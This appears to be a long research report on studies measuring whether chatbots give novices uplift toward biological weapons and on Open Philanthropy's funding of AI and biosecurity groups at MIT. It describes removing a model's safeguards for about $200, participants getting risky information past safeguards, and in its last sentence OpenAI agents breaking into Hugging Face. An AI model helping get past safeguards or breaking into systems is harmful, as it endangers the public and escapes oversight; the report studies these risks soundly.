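Base almost always refused, and Spicy nearly always tried to help. The researchers compared the chat logs with a private checklist of the information someone would need. No participant found everything, although one came very close. All but one said Spicy was much more helpful. The researchers reported that Spicy could lead a user through the most accessible route in 30 minutes, provided the user could recognise and ignore its mistakes. A user with that ability already knows a lot of biology, so this result provides little evidence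 about novices.

The cost comparison is harder to dismiss. Gopal and colleagues estimated that renting the computers to train Llama 2 would cost $3 million to $6 million, while removing its safeguards had cost about $200.

They concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models would make more people able to acquire biological weapons, no matter how good the original safeguards were. They proposed making developers liable for any catastrophe that follows from releasing their weights or failing to protect them from theft, and requiring them to carry insurance. They based the proposal on nuclear power, where plant owners are liable for an accident regardless of who is at fault. Insurers would charge more to cover models with greater biological ability, which would give developers a reason to pay for good independent tests.

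The authors listed the Media Lab, SecureBio, the SecureDNA Foundation and MIT's Center for Collective Intelligence as affiliations, and declared funding from Open Philanthropy. They withheld the detailed chat logs because the logs could be misused, but offered to consider requests from readers with a legitimate interest.

### Uplift and the missing group

Uplift is the difference in performance between a group with access to AI and a group without it. Suppose 100 novices try to plan a difficult experiment, 50 with a chatbot and the web and 50 with only the web. If 20 people in the chatbot group succeed, we need to know how many in the web-only group also succeed to tell whether the chatbot helped.

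| Success with chatbot and web | Success with web only | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 50 (40%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 30 points | 4.0 |
| 20 of 50 (40%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | 10 points | 1.3 |
| 20 of 50 (40%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 0 points | 1.0 |

A researcher who observed only the chatbot group would report the same result in all three cases. Ideally, researchers would compare each person's first attempt at a task with and without the chatbot, but each person has only one first attempt. Researchers usually assign people to the groups at random instead, so that the groups are alike on average.

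Neither 2023 study had a group that used only the web. The hackathon compared a chatbot with safeguards to one without, so it measured the effect of removing the safeguards.

*Propaganda or Science*, a post on the web forum LessWrong from late 2023, made this objection at length. It examined every source on biological risk cited in a paper on open models from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a policy research organisation. The post argued that any case for restricting such models needs evidence that a model provides information people can't easily get elsewhere, and evidence that missing information is what stops them from causing biological harm. It compared this with the atomic bomb, where the main obstacle is getting refined uranium, so censoring physics textbooks would achieve little.

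By that standard the cited evidence was poor. The policy paper cited the classroom exercise twice, and the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, cited it for the claim that AI will increase the number of people able to commit bioterrorism. Sandbrink's *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) also cited the exercise and contained no experiment of its own. Sandbrink gave plausible reasons why a chatbot might teach better than a search engine, such as that it can combine many sources and mention problems the user didn't know to ask about. But he called it an open question whether the chatbots of the time taught better. Anthropic had reported that experts spent more than 150 hours testing its models and saw early signs of danger, but it had not published the underlying data.

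*Propaganda or Science* also criticised a change to the hackathon paper. Critics had complained that any dangerous knowledge in the Spicy model might come from the virology papers used to train it. A revised version then stated that this training had made no appreciable difference, but reported no experiment comparing the model with and without the training.

### The replies

One of the hackathon study's authors replied in the comments and accepted much of the criticism. The author agreed that a web-only group would have made the study substantially more rigorous, and said the team had discussed including one but decided against it. The author also agreed that the paper did not show that existing open models significantly increased the risk of bioterrorism, but said its main claim was about future models.

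The author argued that a chatbot is useful less for supplying facts than for acting as a cheap expert. A beginner in a laboratory mostly asks an older student which method to use and how to check that it worked, and a chatbot can answer such questions. The author also argued that sceptics who expect AI to speed up drug research should expect it to speed up misuse as well, because much of the biology is the same.

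The critic replied that most of these questions sound innocent, so a terrorist could ask a closed commercial chatbot the same things. If so, banning open models would achieve little. This is a good reason not to treat published weights as the main problem, but it doesn't mean either kind of model is safe.

Others defended the policy paper. It said in a footnote that it was not claiming existing models were already too risky, and it recommended that developers assess each model before deciding whether to release the weights. The critic accepted that the difference between present and future models deserved more attention, but complained that the paper made recommendations for now while its factual claims were about an indefinite future.

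A SecureBio employee pointed out that people in biosecurity often hold evidence they think is too dangerous to publish, which probably explains some of their confidence. But outsiders can't check that evidence, and the critic reasonably argued that an organisation asking for new laws based on secret evidence needs to be especially careful with the evidence it does publish.

The two sides disagreed less about the experiments than it first appeared, since both eventually accepted that the studies had not measured uplift. They still disagreed about how much to restrict a technology based on a forecast, and better experiments on 2023 models would not have settled that question.

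### A funder in common

*Propaganda or Science* also pointed out that Open Philanthropy had funded most of the organisations in this chain of citations. It counted about $1.4 million for SecureBio, at least $4 million for the Center for AI Safety, at least $5 million for the Centre for the Governance of AI and $77,000 for Sandbrink. The post suggested that Open Philanthropy might have wanted to learn the truth and paid, through an oversight, for experiments that couldn't reveal it, or might have wanted citations to support a conclusion it had already reached.

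The evidence for the second explanation is weak. A commenter who had worked for 18 months at another organisation funded by Open Philanthropy could recall only one project that the funder had initiated. The critic had cited a paper for the opposite view, that knowledge is not the main obstacle to making a biological weapon. The commenter added that the paper was by a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Open Philanthropy had also funded.

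A common funder can still cause problems without dictating results. It tends to support people who already share its worries, and they may not notice when an experiment could not have produced a reassuring result. Readers who see several organisations make the same claim may also assume that each has its own evidence, when all of them are relying on one classroom exercise.

### Testing the models directly

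SecureBio and its partners introduced the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025. It measures how well a model can solve practical problems in a virology laboratory. The version described in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has 279 questions, 172 of which include an image.

The questions are hard to guess because each gives several statements and the model has to pick out all the true ones. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) used this test and several others like it in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, and they describe sets of 4 to 10 statements. Random guessing would get a set of four completely right once in 16 attempts and a set of ten once in 1,024.

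When the test came out, the best model outscored 94 percent of the expert virologists who took it, even though the experts answered questions in their own specialities. Models have continued to do well on related tests. Reflection AI reports that Beam, an open-weight model released in November 2026, scored 61 percent on SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, compared with 31 percent for experts.

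These scores are much better evidence that chatbots have expert knowledge than the classroom exercise is. But they don't measure uplift, because they compare a model with an expert, and the worry is about novices. Without a specialist's ability to write precise questions and spot bad answers, a novice may ask the wrong thing or believe a mistake.

Open Philanthropy, which had paid for the hackathon study, was also funding SecureBio while it developed this more careful method.

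### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues added the missing comparison group. They gave novices difficult biological problems to solve at a computer. Some novices could use several leading chatbots, while others had only the web. The researchers were affiliated with SecureBio, the University of Oxford, the University of California, Berkeley, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers.

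Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, alternating between the two conditions with each task. Another 47, who could program, each worked on longer assignments in only one condition. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

Novices with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 percent confidence interval, 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use chatbots, so this doesn't show that the novices had become experts. Almost 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting risky information despite the models' safeguards.

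The chatbots often scored higher alone than when a novice was using them. The novices evidently failed to get the best answers out of the models or overruled good ones. This suggests uplift could grow even without better models, as people learn to use existing ones.

Only ten people in the study did all the written tasks, everyone knew which condition they were in, and a few found some of the questions posted online. In one long task, the researchers gave participants the key scientific paper, which probably made the measured effect smaller. The overall effect is so large that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it, but the tasks were all done on a screen.

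### The randomised trial

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied the question in a real laboratory. Most of them worked at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and one was at METR. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use chatbots and the web and 76 to use the web alone.

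Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence: measuring small amounts of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring genetic material. The tasks used unrelated, low-risk materials, so nobody could combine the results into anything dangerous. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones.

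The chatbots were the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters off. The researchers blocked the web-only group's access to chatbots, and the judges didn't know which group had produced each result.

The main outcome, chosen in advance, was success at all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with chatbots (5.2 percent) and five without (6.6 percent) completed all three. The difference could easily be due to chance.

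The chatbot group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, for example, about 53 of the 77 people with chatbots succeeded, compared with about 42 of the 76 people with only the web. The gap of 13.5 percentage points fell just short of statistical significance, though the people who succeeded with chatbots did so about six days sooner. Without the web-only group, the result could have led to an alarming headline that AI had taught two-thirds of a group of novices to grow human cells.

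Hong and colleagues then combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model that they had not planned. They estimated that chatbots multiply the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes 1, which would mean no effect. They put the probability of some benefit at about 86 percent. The chatbot group also got further in 21 of the 22 steps tracked, which makes a small real benefit more believable.

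#### Why the chatbots helped so little

Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single chatbot, probably because videos show the physical technique. The chatbots gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and supplies wrong, and novices couldn't tell. Four in ten participants in the chatbot group never uploaded a picture, although sharing a photo of sick-looking cells is an obvious way to ask for help.

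People who used chatbots more did no better at growing cells than people who used them less. Over the eight weeks, people with access to chatbots came to see them as less helpful, while people without access became more convinced that a chatbot would have helped.

These results support the LessWrong post's suggestion that information may not be the main obstacle. But the researchers had expected cell culture to be hard to learn without a teacher, and it turned out to be much easier, which suggests that even experts are poor judges of which steps will stop a beginner.

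#### What the trial can settle

The trial is good evidence against a very large average effect for novices using mid-2025 models in a laboratory. An average gain above 2.6-fold looks unlikely, but Zhang and colleagues used several of the same models and found a fourfold gain on tests done at a computer. A high test score therefore doesn't translate directly into laboratory success.

The trial is much weaker evidence that chatbots made no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without chatbots and 40 percent with them, but the tasks proved far harder. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds on the main outcome.

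The trial also didn't require participants to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the steps into one project. Its results provide little evidence about trained biologists, who could direct a chatbot better and spot its errors. Average results may be the wrong measure of catastrophic risk, since one unusually able person could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

The trial's biggest limitation is its timing. The newest models it tested came out in August 2025, and participants had them for only the last days or weeks. Models have improved a lot since then, including at using specialised biological software. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial answers the 2023 critics' question for mid-2025 models, but it can't refute the original forecast about future models.

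The Frontier Model Forum (an industry body set up by AI companies), Sentinel Bio, and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded the trial. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on its advisory board, which authorised publication. The companies behind the Forum would benefit from a reassuring result, but the researchers registered their design in advance and published their code, which limits how far anyone could have shaped the findings.

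Open Philanthropy is not among the declared funders, but several people from the earlier work helped with the trial. Lennart Justen, one of the hackathon study's lead authors, sat on the committee that decided which participants had completed the trial properly. Anjali Gopal, another lead author, who had moved to Anthropic, is thanked for helping to design and run the trial, as are several SecureBio staff. The hackathon study had no control group, and the trial partly disproved its alarming result.

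### Use in policy and by companies

The 2023 studies clearly influenced policy papers, but their effect on law is harder to establish. The Senate bill on DNA screening matches a recommendation from the classroom exercise, but the bill's sponsors could easily have got the idea elsewhere, since Soice and colleagues traced the case for universal screening back to 2006.

Companies have used uplift research more directly. Some set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger protection. Anthropic ran its own trials with novices before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon. According to Zhang and colleagues, that result contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply its stricter AI Safety Level 3 safeguards. Company trials of this sort had tended to include only perhaps eight to ten people. The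 laboratory trial doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding, because it did not test acquisition.

Developers' reports in 2026 still relied heavily on tests of knowledge. Hong and colleagues say strong test results may overstate a model's effect on laboratory work, and cite as examples the system cards (safety reports that accompany new models) that Anthropic and OpenAI published that February. But a cautious company can reasonably act on such results, because a laboratory trial takes months and the model may be out of date before it ends.

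Reflection AI reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9 percent of harmful requests across all the categories it tested, and that no comparable open-weight model does better. But the figure describes only the version that Reflection AI released. Someone could retrain Beam as others retrained Llama 2, which is the same problem that the hackathon raised.

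## What the cases have in common: capacity and dependence

Between 2019 and 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended nine direct awards to MIT groups for research on AI and biosecurity. The awards total $26.7 million, about three-quarters of which went to FutureTech.

| Group | Awards | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureTech | 4 | $20,339,360 | 76.2% |
| Esvelt's Sculpting Evolution group | 4 | $4,912,881 | 18.4% |
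| Madry's group | 1 | $1,430,000 | 5.4% |
| All three | 9 | $26,682,241 | 100% |

The award that Open Philanthropy recommended to FutureTech in March 2022 makes up half of the total. The table leaves out the $85,000 course grant and the pneumonia grant to the Koch Institute. FutureTech's share of the funder's own list of MIT grants is higher, about four-fifths, because that list omits the Media Lab.

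Other grants reached people at or near MIT through outside organisations. They belong in a separate table because some of the money also supported people elsewhere.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) | $551,571 | Help for Esvelt's group |
| BERI | $30,000 | Help for Hadfield-Menell's group |
| Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative | $1,926,221 | MIT AI Alignment's office and running costs, including the Harvard club's part of a joint grant |
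| Centre for Effective Altruism | $5,318,000 | Boston office for several biosecurity teams |
| SecureBio | $9,476,487 | SecureBio's own work |

These grants total about $17.3 million, but adding them to the first table would greatly overstate what MIT received. Two smaller sums are missing because nobody has published them: Hadfield-Menell's share of the pooled alignment award and what four MIT students received from the Open Phil AI Fellowship.

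Open Philanthropy gave four times as much in direct awards for measuring AI trends as for Esvelt's biosecurity work. But adding SecureBio, the Boston office and BERI's help brings the biosecurity total to $20.3 million, within half a percent of FutureTech's. The funder seems to have valued the two lines of work about equally, but it put most of the biosecurity money outside the university.

### Small for MIT, large for a group

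Sponsors provided $917.9 million for research on MIT's campus in the 2025 fiscal year, according to MIT's *Operating Financials*. Three of Open Philanthropy's multi-year grants, two to FutureTech and one to Esvelt, covered that whole year. Spread evenly over their terms, they provided $4.9 million for the year, or about half a percent of the total. The gifts to the two groups in early 2025 added $3.9 million, about 1 percent of what foundations gave MIT that year. MIT also runs Lincoln Laboratory, whose sponsors provided another $1,476.1 million, so Open Philanthropy's share of all MIT research funding is even smaller.

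The number of people a group employs can depend on the same funding. From July 2023 to March 2026, two overlapping grants gave FutureTech about $4 million a year. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year in salary, benefits and overhead, the grants would pay for 20 people. The group's study of work tasks had nine authors and its AI risk team has eight members, so this funder could have covered most of the payroll.

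MIT as a whole also relies heavily on one sponsor, the National Institutes of Health (the US government's medical research agency). The agency accounted for 20.8 percent of MIT's sponsored research in 2024, according to figures obtained by The Tech (2025). The money arrives as many separate awards, so a single rejected proposal does limited damage, but a change of policy can do more. MIT sued the agency and the Department of Energy after both tried to cap what they pay for indirect costs.

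### What lasted, and where it is now

None of the nine awards created a professorship, the most durable support a university can give a research subject. Esvelt, Madry and Hadfield-Menell hold faculty posts that MIT would presumably have kept without the grants. The grants may have helped Esvelt get tenure by paying for some of the work on which MIT judged him. Thompson no longer holds his faculty job at Sloan. If the grant money ran out, MIT would have no vacant professorship in his subject that it felt obliged to fill.

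Most of FutureTech's capacity is staff paid from temporary funding, who can leave within months if it isn't renewed. Papers rarely describe how the group cleaned its data or why it rejected the obvious method, so the group loses that knowledge when staff leave.

Datasets last longer than contracts, though some go out of date quickly. In ten years, anyone will still be able to reuse the equation for algorithmic progress. The AI Risk Repository would remain a decent reference for several years after its last update. A list of AI agents from 2025 already describes products that have changed. SecureBio's sewage data are in a public archive and would remain there even if SecureBio closed, but old data can't be used to detect a new virus.

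Of the people trained with this money, several have left for Harvard, Stanford and Anthropic, which serves the funders' aims better than MIT's.

The work on detection and DNA screening ended up in organisations that MIT doesn't control. As a result, the most substantial product of Open Philanthropy's biosecurity grants, an operating detection network with its own laboratory, adds little to MIT's capacity except collaborators across the street.

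### What would have existed without the grants

The detection network probably depended most on Open Philanthropy. Esvelt and his colleagues could have published their 2021 proposal without much money, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already had a programme for finding viruses in arriving travellers. But few donors would have paid for years of sampling in twenty cities in the hope of detecting a virus that nobody had described.

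Without effective-altruist-aligned funding, FutureTech would probably have existed as a much smaller research programme under another name. Thompson was already studying the end of Moore's Law, which MIT CSAIL calls the inspiration for the project, and he would likely have kept writing papers with a few students and co-authors. The Repository and the study with 60,000 evaluations needed more staff than an ordinary federal grant to one investigator usually pays for.

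MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) ran its first semester of reading groups before it received its first office grant, so the club would have existed without the funding. But it might have kept meeting in classrooms and lost momentum whenever a good organiser graduated. Without their fellowships, most of the doctoral fellows would probably have received a stipend from an adviser's grant or from teaching.

The grant to Madry probably made the least difference. By 2021 robustness was a large field, and DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, had its own programme on it. Madry was one of the best-known people in the subject and could have found other sponsors. The Open Philanthropy money may still have given his students more freedom than a defence contract would have.

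The 2023 biology studies were cheap, and the classroom exercise needed little more than an hour of class time. Other funders have since paid for the larger laboratory trial. Without Open Philanthropy, policymakers would likely have got a good answer at about the same time as they did, though the earlier, unreliable answer would have reached them somewhat later.

### Four tests of dependence

A group can get most of its budget from one donor and still be fairly secure. Suppose group A gets 80 percent of its money from a donor whose grant has four years left, and three other funders want to fund the same work. Group B gets only 40 percent from its main donor, but its staff have more reason to worry because that grant ends in three months and nobody else funds the subject.

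So it helps to ask about four things: the donor's share of the budget, the number of other plausible funders, the time until the money ends, and the donor's power to redirect the work. The table covers all four for every case except Madry's grant, which ended in 2024.

| Case | Share of budget | Other funders | Time left on known money | Power to redirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureTech | Unpublished, probably over half | Five named, from government, defence and industry | One grant to July 2027, plus what remains of a 2025 gift | Weak |
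| Esvelt's group at MIT | Unpublished | National Science Foundation in the past | Main grant ended December 2025 | Moderate |
| Hadfield-Menell's group | Probably small | Several for alignment research | BERI grant to September 2027 | Weak |
| MIT AI Alignment | Unpublished, probably most | Small public donations | Unknown; last known grant October 2024 | Strong |
| SecureBio's detection work | Largest share until 2026 | OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI Foundation money for about a year | Moderate |
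| FLI doctoral fellow | All of stipend and tuition | Adviser's grants, teaching | Up to five years | Weak |

The budget shares are mostly estimates. MIT FutureTech names its funders but gives no amounts, and the other groups publish even less. If FutureTech published an annual chart of its funding shares, outsiders could rely much less on estimates.

The ratings in the last column concern work already under way. Open Philanthropy described all of FutureTech's money as support for "modeling the trends and impacts of AI and computing", which is broad enough to cover almost anything Thompson wants to study. Esvelt's 2022 award was more restrictive, because Open Philanthropy tied it mainly to early detection. MAIA's money comes from a budget for bringing people into the field, so the club would have trouble justifying its next grant if it lost interest in recruiting.

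In every case, a funder has more power when a grant comes up for renewal. It can decline the next proposal, or praise one part of it, and the researchers will usually understand what it wants without being ordered to change the subject. This influence leaves almost no trace in public records, so a grant's formal terms can make a group look more independent than its members feel.

By these tests MAIA is the most dependent group, though it would suffer least from losing its funding, because a student club can shrink to a reading group and recover. FutureTech depends on Coefficient Giving for its size but probably not for its survival. Hadfield-Menell's group looks the safest. Esvelt's laboratory faces the most urgent problem because its largest known grant has already ended.

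### Two grants past their end dates

Two large grants have reached their stated end dates: Esvelt's three-year grant, worth about $880,000 a year, in December 2025, and FutureTech's largest grant, worth $3.3 million a year, in March 2026. The most recent public awards to the two groups are the gifts of early 2025. Coefficient Giving may have renewed either grant without publishing the renewal yet. Funders also often let a university spend leftover money after the official end date, so work may have continued.

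FutureTech still has money to draw on. Its 2023 grant from Open Philanthropy supplies about $730,000 a year until July 2027, and the gift of $3.6 million has no known end date. If Thompson had saved the entire gift, it could replace the expired grant for about 13 months, until April 2027, but he has probably spent some of it already. Unless a renewal or one of the other funders replaces the lost money, FutureTech will have to cut its spending before April 2027.

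Esvelt has much less other funding to rely on. The $264,000 gift would replace less than four months of funding from his expired grant. National Science Foundation awards of the kind he won in 2020 normally last five years, so his has probably ended too.

Esvelt did have a chance to apply for more funding in 2026, when Coefficient Giving invited short proposals, due by May 11, for preventing engineered biological threats and improving the response if prevention fails. His work on mirror life and on dangerous biological information would fit that call well, but his project to immunise mice against Lyme disease would not, so he may need two sets of donors for his laboratory.

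On the AI side, Coefficient Giving has been looking for new organisations. Its *Project Tailwind*, from September 2026, is a call for founders to start ambitious AI safety initiatives, so an established university group isn't the obvious applicant. Thompson may still get his renewal through the usual conversations with programme staff, but he now has to compete for their attention with people who propose to start new organisations.

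### When donors fail or change their minds

The field gained and lost a large donor in 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and his colleagues launched the FTX Future Fund that February, and it had committed about $132 million by the end of June. FTX went bankrupt in November. The fund's staff resigned and warned grantees that they would probably never receive many of the promised payments. Grantees also risked losing money they had already received, because the bankruptcy estate could try to reclaim it. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, later agreed to return about $27 million.

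SecureBio is the clearest link to MIT. The fund's public list of grants included $1.2 million for SecureBio to hire staff for Esvelt's work on preventing pandemics. It isn't public how much of this SecureBio received or had to give back. Open Philanthropy's first grant to SecureBio, for $1.4 million, was probably made in the month of the bankruptcy, so it may have been partly a rescue. If it was, SecureBio got through the crisis by relying more on the one big donor that remained.

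That donor, Moskovitz, was also getting poorer, because much of his wealth was in shares of Meta, Facebook's parent company, which lost nearly two-thirds of their value during 2022. His fortune and the one from a cryptocurrency exchange shrank in the same year, even though a social media company and a cryptocurrency exchange seem like very different sources of money.

In 2024, Good Ventures stopped funding work on several causes, including the welfare of insects and other invertebrates, wild animal welfare, and whether AI systems might have experiences that matter morally. A shortage of money was not the reason. Open Philanthropy put the affected grants at less than 5 percent of its annual giving. Moskovitz explained that unusual grants took up his attention and hurt his reputation, in addition to costing him money.

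None of the MIT groups worked on those subjects. But Open Philanthropy's own staff had recommended the grants in those fields, and their support did not save the funding. Esvelt could likewise satisfy his programme officer and still lose the next grant if Tuna and Moskovitz decided that defending secrecy about viruses had become too much trouble.

The Future of Life Institute's pause on new fellowships is a milder case, but it shows that a donor can reconsider even a programme it is proud of. The institute praised its fellows' accomplishments in the same announcement.

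A donor's wealth is therefore a poor guide to how safe a grant is. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, Tuna and Moskovitz gave away more than $600 million in fiscal 2025 and still had about $21 billion, including Moskovitz's own fortune and their foundation's assets. At that pace the money would last about 35 years even if it earned nothing. The couple could fund every MIT group in the first table indefinitely, so the main risk to those groups is that the donors or their staff lose interest.

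### Other money in 2025 and 2026

Schmidt Sciences, founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, is the most visible alternative for AI researchers at MIT. Its AI2050 programme asks fellows to imagine that AI has gone very well by 2050 and to work on what made that possible. *MIT affiliates named 2024 Schmidt Futures AI2050 Fellows* (Halpern, 2024) lists five MIT professors. David Autor studies how AI changes employment, which is close to FutureTech's work on jobs, and Marzyeh Ghassemi studies whether medical models are robust and fair. The other three work on wildlife monitoring, games and strategic decisions, and language models.

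Two more MIT researchers joined the programme in 2025, according to MIT News' *MIT affiliates named 2025 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Fellows*. Tess Smidt designs algorithms for new materials, and Zongyi Li, a postdoc who was due to leave for New York University in 2026, works on faster scientific computing. MIT describes none of the seven projects as an attempt to prevent a catastrophe. Someone at MIT who wants to study AI and employment can therefore apply with some confidence, but the programme looks like a weaker prospect for someone who wants to study whether a model would deceive its overseers.

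The British government has created a fund much closer to that subject. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project had over £27 million for about 60 projects, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That is around £450,000 per project, and recipients come from eight countries. The fund covers computer science, cryptography, game theory and economics. MIT is strong in all four, but it isn't clear whether anyone there has won an award. A second round was due to open in the summer.

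OpenAI supplied about a fifth of that fund. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports OpenAI's promise that the money would not influence how the institute selects projects. This is safer than a direct grant from OpenAI to a laboratory that tests its models, because a government body selects the projects. The OpenAI Foundation's $17.2 million for SecureBio has no such intermediary.

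The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a donor close to effective altruism, is another possible source of money. thezvi (2025), who advised the fund in three rounds, writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he struggled to find applicants worth supporting in 2021, but that by 2025 there were more good ones than the fund could support. The post is a guide to non-profits, so this money looks more accessible to SecureBio or to MAIA's parent organisation than to a professor.

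*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Semafor that wealth from AI could add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which he compared to four or five Gates Foundations. The projection assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public, and Anthropic has since done so. The people who become rich won't necessarily give to AI safety, let alone to MIT, but many Anthropic employees already care about AI safety.

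These donors may be less independent of each other than they appear. Suppose a group has two funders, each with a 10 percent chance of withdrawing in a given year. If their reasons are unrelated, the group has a 1 percent chance of losing both in the same year. If a crash in AI shares would make both withdraw, and nothing else would, the chance is 10 percent.

In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported getting an estimate of 10 percent from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, the OpenAI Foundation and employees of the AI companies are all heavily exposed to AI. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had a direct stake in Anthropic of only about $500 million in November 2025,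 according to Forbes India, or roughly 2 percent of their wealth. Their indirect exposure through Meta and the rest of the stock market could be much larger.

Another commenter suggested that losing the money might not matter much, since AI safety funding would be worth less if AI had stalled. That may be true for alignment research, but it is much less convincing for biosecurity, because an engineered virus would be just as dangerous after a stock market crash, and SecureBio now gets money from both Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation.

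FLI also has a loose connection to Good Ventures through Tuna and Moskovitz, who gave FLI $1 million about a decade ago. The donation shows how small this circle of donors was, but it hardly makes FLI dependent on them, since FLI has had its own wealth since 2021.

### Federal cuts at MIT

Government agencies are the most obvious alternative to private donors, and they have become less reliable. In May 2026 MIT's president said in *A message from President Kornbluth about funding and the talent pipeline* that federally funded research on campus had fallen by more than 20 percent in a year, and new federal awards by as much. Other sponsors were giving more, but total sponsored research on campus was still down 10 percent. Ten percent of the 2025 figure is about $92 million, more than three times the total of the first table.

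By October, Kornbluth was attributing the shortage of graduate places to a $100 million drop in federal research funding, according to UA.News' *MIT cuts graduate program enrollment by 20%*, which cited STAT News. MIT enrolled nearly 500 fewer graduate students than in 2024. Senior professors with long records of winning grants told Kornbluth they were cutting students, postdocs and whole lines of research.

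MIT also has less of its own money to spare. The higher tax on its endowment costs it about $240 million a year, according to The Spokesman-Review's *MIT president blames federal policy shifts for big drop in research*. MIT News' *MIT releases financials and endowment figures for 2026* (2026) reports that the university's investments returned 10.3 percent in fiscal 2026, so it is far from poor. But donors restrict much of an endowment to particular purposes, and Kornbluth said MIT's planned help for the worst-hit groups was not a long-term solution.

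Cuts in federal funding make groups more dependent on private donors even if those donors give no more money. If a laboratory receives $1 million a year from Coefficient Giving and $1 million from federal agencies, a 20 percent cut in the federal money raises Coefficient Giving's share from 50 to 56 percent. The professor then has more reason to please the programme officer.

The cuts also make it harder for MIT to accept a grant from Coefficient Giving, because MIT has to cover much of the overhead itself, and a department that is already laying off staff may be reluctant to do that. Fellowships become more useful, because a laboratory that can't afford to pay a student can take one who arrives with a stipend, but FLI has paused its fellowships.

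Some federal funding is still growing. Kornbluth said MIT researchers had submitted 176 proposals to the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, and MIT News' *MIT projects selected for funding under US Department of Energy’s Genesis Mission* (2026) reported in July that the department had chosen 15 collaborative projects involving MIT. MIT is also seeking support from industry, including through a new computing laboratory with IBM. FutureTech has funding from both IBM and the National Science Foundation, so it is better placed to benefit from either source than MAIA or Esvelt's biosecurity projects.

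### Whether one large funder shapes the research

Critics of concentrated philanthropy worry first that it shapes which questions researchers choose. A researcher who knows that one funder will pay for early detection, and that nobody will pay for an equally good idea about hospitals, will probably write the proposal about early detection. Over ten years, the field will learn a lot about one topic and little about the other, even if nobody lies or suppresses a result. Among the MIT cases, Esvelt's grants come closest to this pattern, although he had begun moving towards biosecurity on his own. FutureTech fits it poorly, since many of its papers are about subjects in which this funder has shown no sign of interest.

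A shared funder can also make agreement look stronger than it is, as with the citations of the classroom exercise. A civil servant who sees FutureTech and Epoch AI on the same chart might take them for two independent sources, although they share a funder and have published together.

There is good evidence that this hasn't stopped them from disagreeing. FutureTech's researchers published a challenge to Epoch AI's figures on falling AI prices, and their later experiments undermined an assumption behind the two organisations' joint estimate of algorithmic progress. Both findings make AI progress look less explosive in some respects, which you wouldn't expect from researchers trying to alarm people on a donor's behalf.

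It is harder to find out whether grantees criticise the funder itself. They have little to gain from doing so. If publicly criticising Coefficient Giving's strategy carried even a 5 percent risk of losing $4 million a year, the expected loss to FutureTech would be $200,000 a year, about the cost of employing one researcher. Most people would keep quiet or make the point privately. Students and junior staff have even more reason to avoid public criticism, because the same funder may also support their next employer.

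Malaria research provides a precedent. In a memo that The New York Times reported in 2008, Arata Kochi, then head of the World Health Organization's malaria programme, complained about the Gates Foundation's dominance. He wrote that many leading malaria scientists had become part of a "cartel" because their funding was linked, and that this made it hard to get independent reviews of research proposals. The foundation replied that it encouraged outside review and a diversity of views. Kochi was defending his own organisation's authority, and his memo is not systematic evidence. But the same problem could easily arise in AI safety, because a limited number of people can judge a paper on algorithmic progress and Coefficient Giving has funded a fair number of them.

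The funder's financial interests could also create a conflict. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and FutureTech and others have since published comparisons of AI companies. Tuna told Forbes India that the couple moved the stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025 to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". That should stop them from profiting personally, but their charitable budget would still rise with Anthropic's value. Stan complains that, across the field, independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. Her example is Redwood Research, which has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving and helped investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

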